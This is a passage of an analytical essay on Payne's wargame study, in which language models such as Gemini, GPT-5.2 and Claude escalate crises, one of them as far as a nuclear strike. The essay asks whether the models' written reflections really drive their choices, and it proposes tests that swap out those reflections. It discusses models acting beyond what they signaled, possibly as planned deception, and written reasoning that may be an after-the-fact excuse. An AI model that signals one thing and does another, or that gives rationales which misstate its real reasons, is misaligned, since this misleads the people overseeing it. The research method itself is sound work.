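Payne wanted to understand why the models acted as they did, which their actions alone cannot show. An action that goes further than the model signaled may be a planned deception, a change of mind or an accident. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at conventional war, but the nuclear attack on turn 19 soon proved it wrong. A researcher can find this error without reading Gemini's reasoning, but can find a possible reason for it only in that text, where Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. A researcher can test this explanation by removing the record of past moves from the prompt and asking for a new forecast.

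His main argument is that the models finish the reflection before they make a forecast, and that both texts are part of the prompt for the decision. The reflection therefore can't be an excuse for a decision that the model has already output, which is an advantage over rationales written after the choice. But experiments that stop traces early have shown that a model's answer can be fixed before it writes any reasoning. The private rationale has even less protection against being an after-the-fact excuse, because the model writes it in the same reply as the action.

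Payne offers three further signs that the reasoning informs the decisions. First, Claude forecast best and won most often, but this compares only three models. Second, Claude described a limit on its own escalation (threatening cities without launching a strategic strike) and never went beyond it. However, the text and behaviour would also match if the same disposition produced both. Third, the gaps between signals and actions follow a pattern. This shows that the behaviour is not random, but it is not evidence about the text.

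He also reports contrary evidence from open-ended games, in which GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its position was deteriorating and that its opponents were exploiting its restraint, and then chose restraint again. A topic model fitted to these texts might well find a topic about the need to restore deterrence, which would lead a reader to expect a tougher policy than the one GPT-5.2 followed.

The three-phase design would allow a direct test of premise 3, because the program passes the reflection to the later phases as text that a researcher can replace. GPT-5.2 could face the same decision many times with its own reflection, with one that Claude wrote about the same position, and with none at all. If its choices changed with the reflection, premise 3 would hold for that part of the text. If they stayed the same, word counts of the reflections would be evidence only of how GPT-5.2 describes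 a crisis.
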